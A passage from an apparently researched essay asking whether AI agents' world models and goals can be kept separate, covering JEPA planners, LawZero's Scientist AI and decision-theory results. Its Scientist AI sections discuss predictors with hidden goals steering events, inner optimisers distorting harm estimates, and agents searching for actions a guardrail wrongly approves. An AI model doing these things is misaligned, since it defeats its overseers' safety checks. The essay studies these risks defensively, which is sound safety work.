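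The other components are not wholly separate either. The configurator adjusts perception and the world model to represent only what is relevant to the task. LeCun also wants the agent to train fast policies that imitate the planner's choices, so that it doesn't have to plan every familiar action. Those policies would require less computation, but they too would combine knowledge and goals.

### What planners of this kind achieved in 2025 and 2026

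Researchers have built the world model and the planning loop, mostly with a much simpler cost function. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that turns video into arrays of features and predicts later features instead of later pixels. This lets it ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of actions. The robot recordings had no labels or rewards.

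A user sets the goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner scores each sequence of actions by how closely the predicted features match those of the picture. With this method, robot arms in two labs grasped objects and moved them to new places, although the model had not been trained on those tasks or on data from those arms. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a similar planner that generated pixels.

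The world model needed no retraining for a new goal, as supporters of separation would hope. But people did some of the planning for pick-and-place tasks. The researchers supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in position. They also set the planner to pursue these for 4, 10 and 4 time steps, respectively.

Later work has improved the world model while keeping the same kind of goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes how to enlarge the part that predicts the effects of actions while keeping the part that turns images into features frozen. Its planner samples many action sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal picture, and samples new ones near them.

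*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of training on prediction alone. A model that only has to predict its own features may drop information that a robot needs, such as the exact position of a small cube. The paper adds the requirements that the features reveal which action the robot took between two moments and that they match the physical positions and motions. The resulting planner succeeded in 100% of trials at navigating between two rooms, 98% at pushing a T-shaped block into place and 87% at moving a cube. Matching the physical state improved success on all four tasks tested.

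Neither requirement specifies a goal, but both reflect the designers' judgement about what a controller will need to know. This is a mild case of Poole and Mackworth's point that the best model depends on its intended use.

These results support separation for short physical tasks where a picture can express the goal. They provide little evidence about LeCun's full agent, with its built-in drives, critic and configurator. A picture of a tidy table doesn't show whether the robot broke a glass while tidying it, and stating richer goals in terms of learned features is a separate problem. Other developers are moving away from separation. Zhu describes "world-action models", which learn to predict observations and generate actions together.

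### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a world model without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

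Bengio takes the laws of physics as his model. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he argued that a good simulator of those laws would make trustworthy predictions because the laws have no preference for any state of the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, divide agency into three ingredients: the actions available to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

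Fornasiere and colleagues define a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. An image classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but it acquires one if its designers count errors on one category double. Language models are a harder case. Fornasiere and colleagues do not consider them goal-directed as predictors of text, but people write with purposes, and a model that continues their text can reproduce those purposes. Further training on human approval then rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

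To avoid this, LawZero would change the training data through a process called *contextualization*, which puts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. If a million web pages claimed that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn about the people who write such pages, and its estimate of the Earth's shape need not change.

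The truth of a claim becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to infer. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that a new drug works. The manufacturer writes that the drug works, which it would do with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were false. Bayes' rule raises the estimate only to 0.6:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If an independent laboratory then makes the same claim, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the drug worked and 0.1 if it didn't, the estimate rises to 0.92. A user should get 0.92 when asking whether the drug works, but a different answer when asking what the manufacturer would say.

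More formally, the predictor Q receives a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. Training should bring that probability close to the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a component, the Explainer, that proposes hidden variables that might account for a record. Whenever somebody claims that a drug works, the Explainer must include "the drug works" among them, and the predictor must give it a probability. This gives the predictor practice with factual statements in fields with few verified facts.

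Those statements might not keep their intended meaning. "The drug works" might come to mean "experts would call the drug effective", which is easier to learn from text and usually has the same answer. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this kind of drift and said he had arguments against it but could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues expect the statements to keep their intended meaning because a single fact can explain many measurements, translations and contradictory claims. They leave testing this to future work, and they specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

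### Keeping consequences out of training

Better data would not be enough, because a predictor can improve its accuracy by changing the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast accurate.

LawZero's remedy is *consequence invariance*. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers, whether actual or anticipated, may not influence its score, the updates to its weights or the choice of which version to keep. It can still learn to forecast what its answers would cause. Training penalises it for getting such a forecast wrong, but never for which outcome its answers cause.

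Bengio and colleagues turn this into a condition on symmetry. They consider every way of relabelling future events, σ, that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the question never changes the answer:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The Bayesian posterior satisfies this condition. A network with random weights almost certainly doesn't, so the argument requires only that the training process treat relabelled predictors alike.

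One of their examples shows what the condition prevents. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next move will be up, and any figure it publishes between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore steer the counter without making a bad forecast. To reach +10, it would publish high probabilities when the counter is below 10 and low ones when it is above. Swapping up and down turns this into steering towards −10, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot do it.

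But it could still steer the counter towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that goal unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The condition protects against a goal only if some symmetry of the world turns that goal into a different one, and it is unclear how many dangerous goals have such a counterpart.

### The 2026 safety argument

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published an argument about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It begins with a guardrail, in which the predictor first estimates the probability of some specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would,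 but also a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

The guardrail relies on the predictor it guards. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it would raise the log-odds of harm above a limit the designers choose, even with the guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the harm many times. The argument has four steps.

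1. **The target is safe.** The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior. The posterior has no hidden goal, and Bengio and colleagues assume that using it behind the guardrail would keep harm below the limit.
2. **Dangerous predictors are rare.** Real training stops short of the target, so they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. They argue that R is tiny, because most ways of being wrong have nothing to do with any particular harm.
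3. **Training doesn't favour them.** C is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band. They argue that C is modest, because consequence invariance removes any signal that would point towards dangerous predictors.
4. **The two numbers give a bound.** In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for training as a whole:

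P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million, at any point during training.

Step 4 is a short proof, and the argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. To illustrate the scale of R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any single one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a neural network's errors often share a cause. A network that overrated the safety of soothing language might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason.

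The rarity of dangerous predictors also proves little without step 3. In his talk, Bengio estimated that a random way of playing Go would beat a reasonable opponent with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet AlphaZero's training found winning policies, because the results of its games showed which changes helped. The safety argument therefore depends on training having no comparable signal that favors harm, even by accident. Such a signal could arise if a feature that training rewards for good reasons happened to be common among dangerous predictors.

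Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute C or R directly. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so researchers can't generate networks at random to sample the low-loss bands where a finished predictor would be. They could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not confirm it.

Readers who doubt step 3 can still accept a weaker result. If enough computation brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't show that a predictor trained for a realistic length of time is safe.

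Both results also measure danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, an honest predictor will rate it as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the predictor.

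### Putting the predictor inside an agent

The last exclusion matters because a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. This is the expected-utility rule with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The better a predictor is separated from goals, the more easily somebody can attach a good or bad one. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only factual questions, and not what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do in their position.

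There are also good reasons to build agents around the predictor, because it does not run experiments. If two theories fit all its data equally well, it averages over them and does nothing to find out which is right. Someone else has to design an experiment to decide between them, and a rival AI that could run its own experiments might learn faster. Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary code can run searches and use tools, with the goals written where people can inspect them and the predictor checking each step.

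Their theorem doesn't show that such a system is safe. Someone still has to define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition an agent couldn't get around would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. An agent that searches many actions for one the guardrail approves may also find one the predictor is wrong about.

Small risks can add up as well. Suppose the initial chance of some disaster is one in a million, and the guardrail approves 1,000 actions that each raise its log-odds by 0.01. If the increases accumulate, the chance rises to about 2%, even though no single action looked dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total stays within the limit, and note that developers would have to check this for each use. The guardrail also treats doing nothing as the safe choice, which is often wrong when a doctor is treating a patient.

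### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

The footballer's forecast was a problem because the forecaster had a reason to lose. Forecasts can also change events when the forecaster has no such reason. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is above 0.5, customers withdraw their money and the true probability of failure is 0.9. Otherwise, it is 0.1. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are then accurate forecasts, and the predictor's choice between them largely decides whether the bank fails.

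Now suppose that regulators rescue the bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and that the probability of failure is 0.1 with a rescue and 0.9 without one. No forecast is then accurate, and the best one, 0.5, is off by 0.4.

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues included the option of having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes any incentive to steer events, but critics object that it also makes the predictions less accurate, since people will read them and act on them. In the second bank example, such a predictor would give 0.9, the regulators would step in, and the forecast would be wrong by 0.8. The forecast would still have been useful, because it would have shown the regulators what would happen if nobody acted.

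The 2026 design has a different answer. The predictor considers each possible forecast q and estimates the probability of the event if the system were to publish q. Separate code then looks for a value of q that matches its own estimate:

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

If several values match, the code has to choose one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow the code to pick the safer forecast, which in the first example would presumably be 0.1. Picking the safer forecast requires ranking outcomes, so it brings back a small utility function, but in code that people can read and audit.

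This answers the objection in principle. In practice, the predictor needs accurate estimates of what would follow from forecasts that nobody has published, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating simple situations in which a published prediction affects the result, and adding the records to the training data. Nobody knows whether a predictor could generalise from these simple cases to banks and elections.

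Retraining creates a slower version of the same loop. Later datasets can include events that earlier predictions influenced, which is harmless if those events enter only as observations. But under this design, developers also must not choose future predictors based on the results of using earlier ones. That would take unusual discipline, because companies normally keep products that have served them well.

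### Goal-directed subprocesses

Another objection is that a large enough search for good predictors may find one that contains an agent. To predict a chess master's next move, a network has to work out which moves are strong, and it may do so by searching for a win. The goal here belongs to the chess master, and the search affects only the forecast. The worrying case is a subprocess with its own goal that predicts accurately during training and later distorts a few important predictions. AI safety researchers call such a subprocess an inner optimiser.

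Bengio and colleagues reply that such a subprocess would have to leave traces. If it worked through the Explainer, its reasoning would appear in statements that people can read. If it bypassed the Explainer, it would have to distort the predictor's estimates of harm. Their design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, so these distortions would raise the loss. Nothing in training would reward the subprocess for what the distortions achieved.

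This makes an inner optimiser less likely but does not rule it out. Training minimises an average over a vast number of questions, so a few wrong answers barely change it. The argument from rarity is also weaker for harms that need only a few wrong answers, such as approving a single transfer of the system's own weights to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations.

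Bengio considers some hidden knowledge tolerable. He expects that, with enough data and computation, the predictor may fail to report things it has worked out but will not confidently assert something false. A guardrail could then block any action the predictor is unsure about. But an inner optimiser of the kind critics fear would give confident, false assurances of safety. The argument that a predictor with limited training would not do this depends on C and R.

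## The case that the division lies in our description of the agent

LeCun and Bengio both assume that an agent's knowledge and goals are different things, which engineers can put in different places. A long tradition in decision theory gives reasons to doubt this. Its followers start with an agent's choices and treat probabilities and utilities as a summary of them. Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls them *constructivists*. One of them, the philosopher Patrick Maher, described attributions of probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If they are right, the division between knowledge and goals is a feature of the summary, and the agent need not contain two separate things that correspond to it.

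Constructivists can point to a mathematical fact: many different pairs of beliefs and goals lead to exactly the same choices.

### What Savage proved

Savage's theorem of 1954 might seem to contradict this, because it derives a single set of probabilities from preferences alone. Savage described a decision in terms of *states* of the world (one of which is true), *consequences*, and *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to every state. The agent ranks all possible acts. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it has to be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in circles. The other main conditions are:

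- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
- Exchanging a worse consequence for a better one improves an act, whichever states the exchange affects.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

An agent that meets these and a few technical conditions chooses as if it maximised

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

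where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. The theorem yields exactly one P, and a u that is fixed except for its scale and zero point. It seems to follow that anyone who watched a person's bets closely enough could work out what the person believes.

The problem is the term u(f(s)), which gives a consequence the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that Savage's conditions exclude only some of the ways utility could vary between states. They exclude an agent who prefers tea to beer in the rain and beer to tea in the sun, but not one who has the same preferences in all weather and cares about everything twice as much in the rain. P is unique only if the theorist assumes that utility does not vary in this second way. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this assumption a convention that no choice could refute.

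Baccelli gives an example with two currencies. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning a dollar if a candidate is elected and winning one if the candidate loses. An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude she gives the candidate a 1/2 chance of winning. Now suppose that a euro will buy one dollar after a victory and two dollars after a defeat. She will value a euro bet on defeat twice as highly as a euro bet on victory. An economist who assumes instead that a euro is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude she gives the candidate a 1/3 chance. Both economists can predict all her bets, and no one can tell from the bets which currency has the constant value.

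### Trading probability for utility

The currencies are a case of a general recipe. Let P(w) be the probability of state w and U(o, w) the utility of outcome o in that state. Choose any positive number f(w) for each state, multiply the probabilities by it, and divide the utilities by it:

P′(w) = P(w) · f(w) / Z

U′(o, w) = U(o, w) / f(w)

Dividing by Z, the sum of P(w) · f(w) over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply each new probability by the new utility for the same state, so f(w) cancels. The result is the act's original expected utility divided by Z. Since Z is the same for every act, the ranking of the acts doesn't change.

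Suppose a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A plain description of the walker assigns rain a probability of 1/2 and uses the utilities in the first row below. A gloomy description doubles the weight on rain and halves the utility of every outcome in which it rains.

| Description | Chance of rain | Carry (rain, dry) | Leave (rain, dry) | Expected utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving |
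|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Gloomy | 2/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

The gloomy walker thinks rain is more likely but cares less about what happens if it rains. The two walkers would also agree about any other act, such as taking the bus.

New evidence does not distinguish the two walkers either. Suppose the barometer falls, which is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. By Bayes' rule, the plain walker's probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the gloomy walker's from 2/3 to 4/5. For both, carrying is now exactly twice as good as leaving, with expected utilities of 5.33 and 2.67 for the plain walker and 3.2 and 1.6 for the gloomy walker.

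The gloomy walker would go on expecting rain with probability 2/3 even after years in which it rained on half the days. That looks like a failure to learn, which is a good reason to prefer the plain description. But this reason depends on a premise about how sensible people learn from records, which we cannot infer from the walker's choices.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has given a version of the recipe in which utility depends only on the outcome, so the new utility is U(o)/f(w). This works only if the description of each outcome includes the state in which it occurs. For example, the walker could arrive in dry clothes whether or not it rained. If the outcome is just "dry clothes", it has a single utility, but the recipe requires halving that utility in one state and leaving it unchanged in the other.

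In ordinary life the ambiguity is usually only partial. A colleague who saw the doctor switch drugs could not tell whether the doctor's beliefs or values had changed, but might learn which from later choices. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both switch from funding a malaria charity to funding research on aligning AI. April has raised her estimate of the research's chance of success from 0.001% to 10%, while Autumn has come to value success 10,000 times as highly as before. If an expert persuaded both of them that the chance really is 0.001%, April would go back to malaria and Autumn would not. No such test could distinguish the two walkers, because they agree about every decision.

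### Jeffrey, Bolker and the rotated axes

Savage's framework asks a lot of the agent. It has to rank every way of pairing states with consequences, including an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the separate lists of states, acts and consequences. In his theory, "it rains" and "I carry the umbrella" are both propositions, and every proposition has both a probability P and a desirability V. The desirability of A is an average over the different ways Aᵢ in which A could be true:

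V(A) = Σᵢ V(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A)

Suppose the walker has not decided what to do and gives a probability of 1/4 to each combination of act and weather. The desirability of carrying is then 5 and that of leaving is 4, as before.

Jeffrey's richer ranking rules out the gloomy description. For the plain walker, "I carry the umbrella and it rains" has a desirability of 6 and "I carry the umbrella" has 5, so the first is better news. The gloomy description reverses the order, with figures of 3 and 3.33. Nobody can choose whether it rains, so no choice among acts would have revealed this difference.

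A different trade-off survives, however. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the following change leaves the ranking of all propositions as it was:

P′(A) = P(A) · (c·V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a·V(A) + b) / (c·V(A) + d)

The four constants have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down.
- c·V(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that the agent thinks possible, which keeps the probabilities positive.
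- c·V(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This keeps the total probability at 1.

If c is 0, only the scale and zero point of V change; otherwise, the probabilities change too. For the walker, V(T) is 4.5, the average over all four combinations, so a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.08 and d = 0.64 meet the conditions.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, dry | 0.25 | 8 | 0.32 | 6.25 |
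| Carry, rain | 0.25 | 6 | 0.28 | 5.36 |
| Carry | 0.50 | 5 | 0.52 | 4.81 |
| Carry, dry | 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 4.17 |
| Leave | 0.50 | 4 | 0.48 | 4.17 |
| Leave, rain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, but the walker's apparent beliefs have changed. Rain used to have a probability of 0.5 whatever the walker did. It now has a probability of 0.54 if the walker carries the umbrella and 0.33 if the walker leaves it behind, as though leaving it were a sign of good weather.

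In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) accept that an agent doesn't have one unique value function. The probabilities are unique, however, if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because c·V(A) + d is then negative for some proposition unless c is 0.

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations and credits the idea to his colleague Scott Garrabrant, has put Bolker's result into a picture. Draw each proposition as an arrow that extends P to the right and Q = P · V upwards, so that its slope is its desirability. If two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. Bolker's transformation becomes

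P′ = dP + cQ

Q′ = bP + aQ

which can rotate, stretch or slant the whole drawing but never flips it over. In Demski's reading, nothing in the agent's preferences marks one direction on the page as the probability axis. He has also suggested that an agent could have an expected value for every event without having a utility function that these values are expectations of.

Some readers thought this was a neat trick with no deeper meaning. Demski worked through a similar case, in which a traveller chooses between two paths. He agreed that the new correlation between act and world was weird, but held that it follows from the axioms.

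### Whether ambiguity means that the parts are missing

Three programs that control an umbrella-carrying robot can behave identically but be built differently. The plain program stores a probability of 1/2 for rain in one file and the plain walker's utilities in another. The gloomy program stores 2/3 and the gloomy utilities, also in two files. The third program has a table that lists what to do in every situation, with no probabilities or utilities. An engineer who opened the files would see which two programs have separate parts and what numbers those parts contain.

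The ambiguity therefore limits what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. It is not evidence that the agent lacks a separate world model and utility function, because the same ambiguity would exist even if the two were completely separate.

It also matters which pair of numbers a system contains. Suppose the engineer notices that it rains on half the days and corrects the gloomy program's 2/3 to 1/2. The program now gives carrying the umbrella a value of 3.5 and leaving it a value of 4, so the robot leaves it at home. The plain program needs no correction, and its robot still carries the umbrella. The two programs had always made the same choices, but correcting the world model of one changed what it did. Improving a system's knowledge while leaving its goals alone can therefore make its behavior worse, because goals that work well with a mistaken world model may work badly with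 a correct one.

Under Elliott's test, two descriptions amount to the same thing if one translates into the other as metres translate into inches. The independent parts of one must match the independent parts of the other, and a fixed rule must turn each old number into its new one. Multiplying every probability by 10 passes this test. So does replacing each probability p with 10ᵖ, as long as the formula for combining probabilities with utilities changes to match. The gloomy description fails because an outcome worth 4 becomes worth 2 when it rains but stays at 4 when it is dry, and no rule that takes only the old number can produce both results.

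Elliott concludes that descriptions related in this way represent different psychologies, even if they predict the same preferences. This conclusion depends on realism, the view that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. A constructivist has no reason to accept realism about people. Realism is clearly true of the plain and gloomy programs, and whether it is true of a trained network depends on what is inside the network.

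### The orthogonality and obliqueness theses

A related dispute concerns whether goals stay the same as an agent becomes more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, added a stronger form: making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Taylor reads this as a claim about the length of the shortest program for an agent:

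length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

If this is right, the code for intelligence can be reused with any goal. The *diagonality thesis*, at the other extreme, is that all agents come to have the same final goals as they grow more intelligent. Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality and diagonality theses. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that agents' goals tend to change as their intelligence grows, but don't all become the same. She also thinks that agents can't generally be divided into goals that stay fixed as the agent thinks and beliefs that converge on a single answer.

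One of her arguments starts from bounded rationality, the limits on an agent's computing power. No agent can maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated world. A simple agent will therefore have inconsistent preferences, and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until its money ran out. Agents tend to remove such cycles as they become more intelligent, so their preferences change.

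This is a real link between intelligence and goals, but it mostly concerns the form of the goals. An agent with orderly preferences can still want paperclips, staples or human happiness. Muddled preferences could also be stored separately from the world model. A better example of Taylor's point is that an animal that cannot do mathematics cannot value an elegant proof. Valuing the proof requires concepts that only a richer world model contains, which is also why a change of ontology can disrupt a utility function.

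Taylor also argues from the trade-off between probability and utility. Beliefs obviously depend on intelligence, so if theorists can shift content from beliefs to values without changing any choice, then values probably depend on intelligence too. She considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality, and the umbrella programs illustrate why. The plain program can change its probability with every barometer reading while its utilities stay the same. Those stored utilities don't depend on anything just because an equivalent gloomy description exists.

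Taylor's most technical argument uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Many small programs bet on the statements, the market prices serve as probabilities, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the axioms, and their long-run probabilities depend on how the algorithm was set up. Two such algorithms can therefore disagree forever, which counts against the diagonality thesis. But the probabilities of these statements still shift as the algorithm finds connections between them and other statements. Taylor imagines adding symbols for utility to the same system. The algorithm would then revise its judgements about utility as it ran, but two such algorithms might not converge on the same judgements.

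The revision happens because this design includes utilities among the things the algorithm estimates. A designer could instead write the utility function as a fixed program and use logical induction only to predict its output. Suppose an agent gets a reward for pressing a green button if a certain 300-digit number is prime, and for pressing a red one if it isn't. As the agent calculates, its estimate of the value of pressing green changes, but the rule that defines the reward stays the same. This resembles the doctor whose view of a drug changes after a trial.

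Taylor answered that if a goal depends on a statement that no proof can settle, the estimates have nothing to converge on, and that nobody can list all such statements in advance. A critic replied that this is just a difficulty in computing the goal, which the strong orthogonality thesis already allows for. The exchange does not refute the thesis for goals like winning at chess. It does draw attention to the algorithm's starting odds, which the two-part picture tends to leave out. These odds can permanently influence the algorithm's choices, though they are neither knowledge gained from evidence nor anything the agent wants.

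Human reflection is harder to divide into beliefs and values. Some people who read the philosopher Peter Singer come to care much more about strangers in distant countries. Most of them already knew that people suffer far away, so the arguments seem to have changed what they want without giving them any new fact about the world. This is a problem for a follower of Hume who says that these readers always cared about suffering and have only noticed where it occurs. Taylor concludes that human brains do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. Even if she is right, engineers might be able to build a machine that keeps the two separate.

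She also argues that simple designs with separate beliefs and values would produce inner optimisers given enough computing power. Her examples are mostly thought experiments about idealised algorithms. They suggest that a division built into a design might not last, which would be a practical problem even if the division were real at the start.

Yudkowsky's main argument for orthogonality relies on the same trade-off. Suppose aliens offered humanity something of enormous value in return for paperclips. People would use all their ingenuity to make them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same ingenuity. Taylor objects that the story replaces a value with a belief, and that cleverer people would keep revising their beliefs about what the aliens will trade for. That is a fair point about the people in the story, but an agent that simply wants paperclips has no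 belief about aliens to revise, although it may still have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

How oblique goals are is still an open question. Taylor roughly guesses that they are about 3 degrees from fully diagonal, but she says it is unclear what question she is answering.

### Evidence that can pin down beliefs

If an agent does have definite beliefs, an observer with the right evidence may be able to identify them. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) presents a method that uses bets about a second, carefully chosen fact.

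In his example, a man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, and an economist wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery nine times as likely as continued paralysis, which gives a probability of 0.9. But she may value money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

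Suppose the man can enter a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't learn which he got. The economist offers her bets on whether he got the drug, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Once his health is settled she has no reason to care what he took, so these bets reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. They show that she thinks he probably had the drug if he recovers (0.8), and less probably if he doesn't (0.4). Let r be her overall probability of recovery. Since she knows that the chance of getting the drug is 0.5,

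0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. A fifth of that 0.25, or 0.05, belongs to the case in which he recovers on the placebo. Half of all the probability belongs to the placebo, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The placebo does nothing, so 0.1 is also what she believed before anybody mentioned a trial. Combined with the insurance choice, it implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

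The method assumes that the wife doesn't care about the drug for any other reason, such as side effects, that she believes the placebo makes no difference, and that she accepts the figure of 50%. Tsakas points out that her choices cannot verify any of these assumptions, although they can sometimes show that one is false. But they are much easier to believe than the assumption that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. Tsakas also assumes that she has an actual belief to discover. A constructivist could follow every step and still regard 0.1 as another convenient summary.

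Another approach is to stop treating preferences as the only evidence. The philosopher James Joyce did this in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a book first published in 1999. He began with two rankings, one of how likely the agent thinks things are and one of how much it wants them, both under various suppositions. If the rankings meet his conditions, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for their unit and zero point. A walker who judges rain and dry weather equally likely must then assign each a probability of 1/2, so the gloomy description is wrong. Joyce thought it was a mistake to try to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire.

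The drawback is that judgements of likelihood are not choices, and economists who work only with observed choices exclude what people say about their own beliefs. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepted that true probabilities would have to come from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Others tried to identify beliefs from choices alone. The economist Jacques Drèze argued that this is possible only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disputes that this influence is always necessary. He shows that some rivals to expected utility theory leave less room for the trade-off, so choices can sometimes identify beliefs without such influence.

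### Lewis on desire as belief

Even if an observer can identify beliefs, it is a further question whether desires are anything more than beliefs of a special kind. Some opponents of Hume hold that a rational person wants something exactly as much as the person believes it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis set out to refute them in *Desire as belief*, an essay first published in 1988. He stated their view in Jeffrey's framework. For every proposition A there is another proposition Å, roughly "A is good", such that

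V(A) = P(Å)

with desirabilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If this were true, anyone who knew all of an agent's beliefs would also know its desires, and the agent would not need a separate utility function.

Lewis argued that no agent could keep to this equation while learning from evidence in the standard way. Hájek and Pettit explain the simpler of his two proofs. In Jeffrey's theory V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, given that A is true, so learning A should leave V(A) unchanged. But learning A changes the probability of Å from P(Å) to P(Å | A). If the equation holds both before and after, the two must be equal:

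P(Å | A) = P(Å)

The belief that A is good must therefore be independent of whether A happens, but ordinary evidence can make the two dependent. For example, let A be "the town builds the bridge" and Å be "building the bridge is good".

| | Bridge, good | Bridge, not good | No bridge, good | No bridge, not good | P(Å) | P(Å given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
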